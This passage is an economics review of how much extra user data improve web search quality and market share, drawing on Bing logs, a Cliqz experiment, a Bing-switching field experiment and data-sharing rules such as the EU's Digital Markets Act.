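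Most of the measurements come from web search, where Google has about 90% of the global market. Antitrust authorities allege that Google's data help it keep that share, while Google argues that returns to data are modest. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's search logs and a field experiment with users to measure the returns to data and their effect on market share for Google and Bing in the United States.

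### How much more data improve search results

The usual measure of search quality is the click-through rate, the share of searches that lead to a click, often counting only clicks on the top result. Common queries have higher click-through rates than rare ones, but this may be because common queries such as "facebook" are easier to answer, rather than because the search engine has more data on them.

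In *Scale Effects in Web Search*, He, Kannan and colleagues (2017) separated the effect of more data from differences in query difficulty by following new queries as they became more common. From the logs of two large search engines, they picked about 8,000 queries on one engine and 10,000 on the other. Each query had fewer than 200 clicks in the first three months and between 1,000 and 2,000 over the whole year. Over roughly its first 1,000 clicks, a query's click-through rate rose by about 2 percentage points. In the full logs, the gap in click-through rate between rare and common queries was around 20 points, so most of that gap probably reflects how hard the queries are.

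On one of the engines, about 98% of clicks went to pages the engine already knew, however many clicks the query had received, so the improvement came from ranking known pages better. He et al. also found that an engine can learn about a rare query from similar ones. They grouped 1.1 billion rare queries by what people clicked and found about a tenth as many distinct intentions. More data made links between similar queries easier to find.

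Allcott and colleagues used a similar approach with Bing's logs. They took 43,991 search terms that Bing had no record of in the previous year and tracked every search for them over the next year, about 12 million. Comparing each query with itself over time removes differences in difficulty between queries, but the reasons for searching can also change. People who search for a news event on the first day may want to read about it, while those who search later may only want to check a date, which they can do without clicking. Clicks on new queries do tend to fall over time.

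To remove this drift, the researchers counted only changes in clicks that came from a change in Bing's top result. This requires a strong assumption, that extra data affect clicks only through which results Bing shows and in what order. The assumption would fail if, for example, Bing also used the data to redesign its page for particular queries. Their estimate of the click-through rate after n searches for a query is

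α + β · (n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), with α = 0.181, β = 0.0056 and θ = 0.946.

If θ were exactly 1, this would be a logarithm, and every doubling of the data would add the same amount. With these values, a doubling adds about 0.4 percentage points for a query with one past search and about 0.6 points for a query with 1,000.

Google has roughly 4.3 times Bing's market share. According to the formula, access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate on the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. Most of the benefit of extra data comes from rare queries. About 39% of Bing searches are for queries that people enter fewer than 100 times a year.

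Allcott and colleagues call this analysis more speculative than the rest of their study. They estimated the formula from new queries alone and applied it to popular ones, which have far more data. Their first estimate also left out learning from similar queries. Including it raised the predicted gain only from 1.3 to 1.5 points.

Other estimates are of similar size. He et al. found a gain of about 2 points as a query goes from 300 to 1,900 searches, where the Bing formula gives 1.5. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found a gain of 3 to 5 points on Yahoo between the first search and the 5,000th, where the formula gives 6.1. They also found that an engine learns faster when it knows more about individual users (as described in Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, 2025), so two engines with equal numbers of searches can learn at different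 speeds.

### An experiment with a small search engine

Klein and colleagues came closest to the ideal experiment, which would change only the amount of data. Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, ran the same algorithm on the same queries with different amounts of past user data. The queries were a representative set from German users in April 2020. The researchers also collected results for these queries from Google and Bing, and outside assessors rated the results without knowing which engine they came from.

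More data improved Cliqz's results substantially for rare queries but hardly at all for popular ones. On popular queries, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's. Google's results were only slightly worse on rare queries than on popular ones, but Cliqz's were much worse. Klein and colleagues conclude that rare queries account for the overall difference in quality between the engines. The assessors rated Google best overall, followed by Bing and then Cliqz, the same order as their market shares in Germany.

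Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in this study, compared with 39% on Bing. He and colleagues, by contrast, describe popular queries as the majority of searches. The share of rare queries depends on the engine and on where researchers draw the line between rare and popular. This share matters a great deal because a small engine can already compete on popular queries.

A gain of 1 or 2 percentage points in click-through can also matter more than it sounds. He and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, give an example. Both search engines in their study had click-through rates of around 70% on rare queries. If a newcomer could reach 60% without any data, a gain of 2 or 3 points would close 20% to 30% of the gap. The 60% is invented, but the example shows that the value of data depends on how far apart the rivals are.

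### How much better results attract customers

Allcott and colleagues ran their experiment in spring 2024 with desktop users in the United States, recruited from an online survey panel. In total, 2,354 people installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results come from the 1,461 who met the study's conditions, such as using one search engine consistently, and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google, and the researchers randomly assigned these users to four groups.

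| Group | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | About 1% of searches on Bing |
| Active Choice | Asked which search engine people wanted as their default and helped them set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Switch Bonus | Paid people $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | During the two weeks, Bing's share was 31%, 64% or 74%, depending on the payment. Of those who switched for $10, 33% stayed |
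| Default Change | Paid people $10 to switch to Bing for two days, then left them alone | Of those who did so, 46% were still using Bing after two months |

Being asked to choose a search engine had almost no effect on Google users, but using Bing for two weeks did. When researchers later asked people why they had stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Google users had underestimated Bing and had no reason to try it, because their browsers already used Google. Google's advantage resembles the incumbent's reputation advantage in the simulations, except that most customers had never tried the rival.

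Among people in the Default Change group who stayed with Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine.

To measure how people respond to search quality, the researchers used the extension to reverse the order of the ordinary (unpaid) results on each Bing page for about half of the people they paid $10 to switch. The share of searches with a click on the top result fell by 15.3 percentage points, from about 24%, and people rated Bing's results as less relevant. Before trying Bing, Google users had expected its results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

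Yet reversing the results reduced Bing's market share among these users by only 3.4 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to 9 points. Google's internal experiments, which the court described in the US antitrust case, similarly suggested that much worse results would cost it little revenue.

The estimate is imprecise and shows only that the response is modest. In the main model, the reversed ranking made Bing worth 2 cents less to a user over two weeks. When the researchers reweighted the sample to match American computer users, it made Bing worth 5 cents more, with a standard error of 19 cents. The participants were paid survey-takers, and the experiment covered only desktop computers, where switching may be easier than on a phone.

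Inattention protects Bing as well as Google. In the model, Bing has about 78% of users on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, and only about 1% on Google's Chrome. When the researchers asked Bing users to choose, Google's share among them rose from about 4% to 18%. Bing therefore keeps receiving data from customers who do not choose by quality, like the coin-tossers in the theorems, though they use Bing because of a default rather than by chance.

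### How strong the whole loop is

These figures give a rough estimate of g for Bing. If Bing lost 1 point of its 11% market share, it would have about 9% less data, and the formula predicts that its click-through rate would fall by about 0.08 points. In the experiment, Bing lost 3.4 points of market share when click-through fell by 15.3 points, or 0.22 for each point of click-through. Losing 1 point of market share would therefore lead Bing to lose about 0.02 points more, so g is about 0.02. If the loss in the experiment were 9 points, the upper limit, g would be about 0.05. These estimates probably overstate the strength of the loop, because they treat everyone as if they had just tried Bing and were choosing with care.

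Aridor and colleagues object that the argument from diminishing returns considers a learner in isolation, and the same objection applies to these estimates of returns to data. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the 24.8% figure leaves out any effect of better results on Bing's market share. They then include that effect by simulating a market in which each engine's quality depends on its share and its share depends on its quality.

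The table gives Google's share of the US desktop market in these simulations. The last column uses the strongest response to quality that the experiment allows.

| Scenario | Without the loop | With the loop | With the loop and a strong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's market | 88.9% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Chrome users have to choose a search engine | 87.6% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Bing becomes the default everywhere | 50.1% | 50.0% | 49.5% |
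| Everyone knows both engines and chooses freely | 75.8% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, and Bing also gets Google's data | – | 75.6% | 74.8% |
| Bing gets Google's data and nothing else changes | – | 88.9% | 88.9% |

The loop makes the effect of a change in the market about 1% larger, or at most about 4% larger with the strong response. Isolated measurements do leave out a real effect, as the objection holds, but between Google and Bing it is tiny. For a death spiral, the two responses multiplied together would have to be 20 to 50 times as large as the rough estimates above.

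Bing competes at a disadvantage even though the data feedback loop is weak. If everyone knew both engines and chose freely, its share would rise from 11% to 24%, so it loses more than half of its potential customers to unfamiliarity and inattention. This gap is lasting, but the feedback loop does little to widen it. Bing's situation is closer to the lock-out that Lucier and colleagues describe, in which customers stop checking a firm, than to one in which the firm stops learning.

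The simulations do not cover an engine much smaller than Bing. According to the Bing formula, an engine with 1% of Bing's data would have a click-through rate on the top result of about 20.0%, almost 5 points lower than with Google's data. This is a rough extrapolation, because such an engine would have no data on many rare queries. The Cliqz results also suggest that the disadvantage is serious at that size. If users responded as they did in the experiment, a 5-point gap would reduce the small engine's market share by about 1 point among people who had tried it. That is not enough to cause a spiral, but it would give users another reason to leave.

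The simulations also assume that Google would not respond to a rival that had its data. Allcott and colleagues think that if Google did respond, for example by changing its page design, data sharing would be even less effective. They also measured customers' reactions over two months, and people might notice a difference in quality only after longer use.

The working paper *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) has authors with ties to both Google and Microsoft. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff have worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's Bing supplied the logs. Gentzkow has done litigation consulting for Google and has belonged to a research network that Microsoft funds. At least one author disclosed additional relationships of possible relevance in the paper. The results do not clearly favour either company, since the small effect of data sharing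 supports Google's case and the large effect of unfamiliarity supports Bing's.

### What happens when a firm loses a leader's data

A smaller firm can sometimes pay to benefit from a leader's data. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a Chinese app that offers news, video and search. About 100 million people a month used its search suggestions, the phrases that appear as someone types a query. The company was new to search. It bought suggestions from a leading search engine, and its algorithm ranked them together with the company's own.

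For 108 days in 2021, the company withheld the leader's suggestions from a random half of 2.39 million users. The same algorithm ranked suggestions for both halves, but it learned from each half's users separately. The click-through rate on suggestions was 4.6% lower in the half that didn't see the leader's suggestions.

The estimated loss fell from 8–9% in the first three weeks to about 4% in the last few. It was smaller for queries that the same user or other users had already entered. Lei and colleagues therefore attribute the recovery to the company's own data, which accumulated faster once its suggestions no longer competed with the leader's. They considered other explanations, including that people got used to worse suggestions, but new users showed the same recovery.

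The firm with less data therefore got worse at first and then partly caught up, the opposite of a death spiral. It could catch up because it kept its customers. The number of searches did not fall, and people used the search button 5.7% more often instead of clicking on a suggestion. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions leads to a 1.85% fall in clicks on the top search result, so losing the leader's data would have reduced the company's clicks on the top result by less than 1%.

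This is weaker evidence about how customers choose between firms. Suggestions are one feature of an app that people also open for news and video, and nobody told users where the suggestions came from. More users might have responded to a difference they could see and compare.

The experiment also shows a drawback of relying on a leader. The company received finished suggestions without the data behind them, and could not easily use them to train its own system. Some contracts forbid such training. Lei and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2024 terms, which barred customers from using its API's output to develop a competing product. A firm in this position gets a better product immediately but learns more slowly.

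Evidence on the value of personal data is mixed. Lei and colleagues describe a field experiment on the shopping platform Alibaba in which Sun and colleagues (2024) stopped using personal data for recommendations, and both engagement and purchases fell significantly. But Chiou and Tucker (2017) found no change in click-through rates when Yahoo and Microsoft cut how long they kept individual searchers' data to 90 days. One possible reason is that good shopping recommendations depend heavily on a person's tastes, while many searches have the same best answer for everyone. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, Alibaba's loss is partly a loss of within-user learning, which does not help a firm attract new customers.

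### Legal duties to share search data

The European Union has begun to require data sharing in search. Its Digital Markets Act applies to large platforms that it calls gatekeepers. Under Article 6(11), a gatekeeper must give rival search engines, on request, the ranking, query, click and view data that the gatekeeper's users generate, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The EU has enforced the Act since March 2024.

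The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, and a federal court in Washington ruled in 2024 that Google was a monopolist and had acted anticompetitively. As a remedy, the court ordered Google in September 2025 to give qualified competitors access to part of its search index and some data on how users interact with its results.

The effect of data-sharing duties depends on who receives the data. In the simulation by Allcott and colleagues, sharing data with Bing has almost no effect, even when users are well informed. In 2020 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority described a "catch 22 situation" in which helping users to choose would achieve little until rival engines had enough data. But in the simulation, combining informed choice with data sharing lowers Google's share by only 0.1 percentage points more than informed choice alone, or by 0.5 points more if users respond strongly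 to quality.

For an engine of Cliqz's size, sharing could matter much more, because it would supply data on the rare queries that the engine answers badly. Klein and colleagues think mandatory sharing is necessary for more competition in search, but probably not sufficient. One of them, Jens Prüfer, also co-wrote the model in which sharing prevents a market from tipping. Rare queries are the most likely to identify a person, so a privacy rule that removed them from the shared data would remove what a small engine needs most.

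Allcott and colleagues find that remedies work better when they get people to try the rival. If Bing were the default everywhere, Google's share would fall by 39 percentage points, but users would lose the equivalent of about $73 each per year, because many who prefer Google would never switch back. If Bing were the default for two weeks and browsers then asked users to choose, Google's share would fall by 15 percentage points with almost no loss to users. Bing would then gain data from its new customers.
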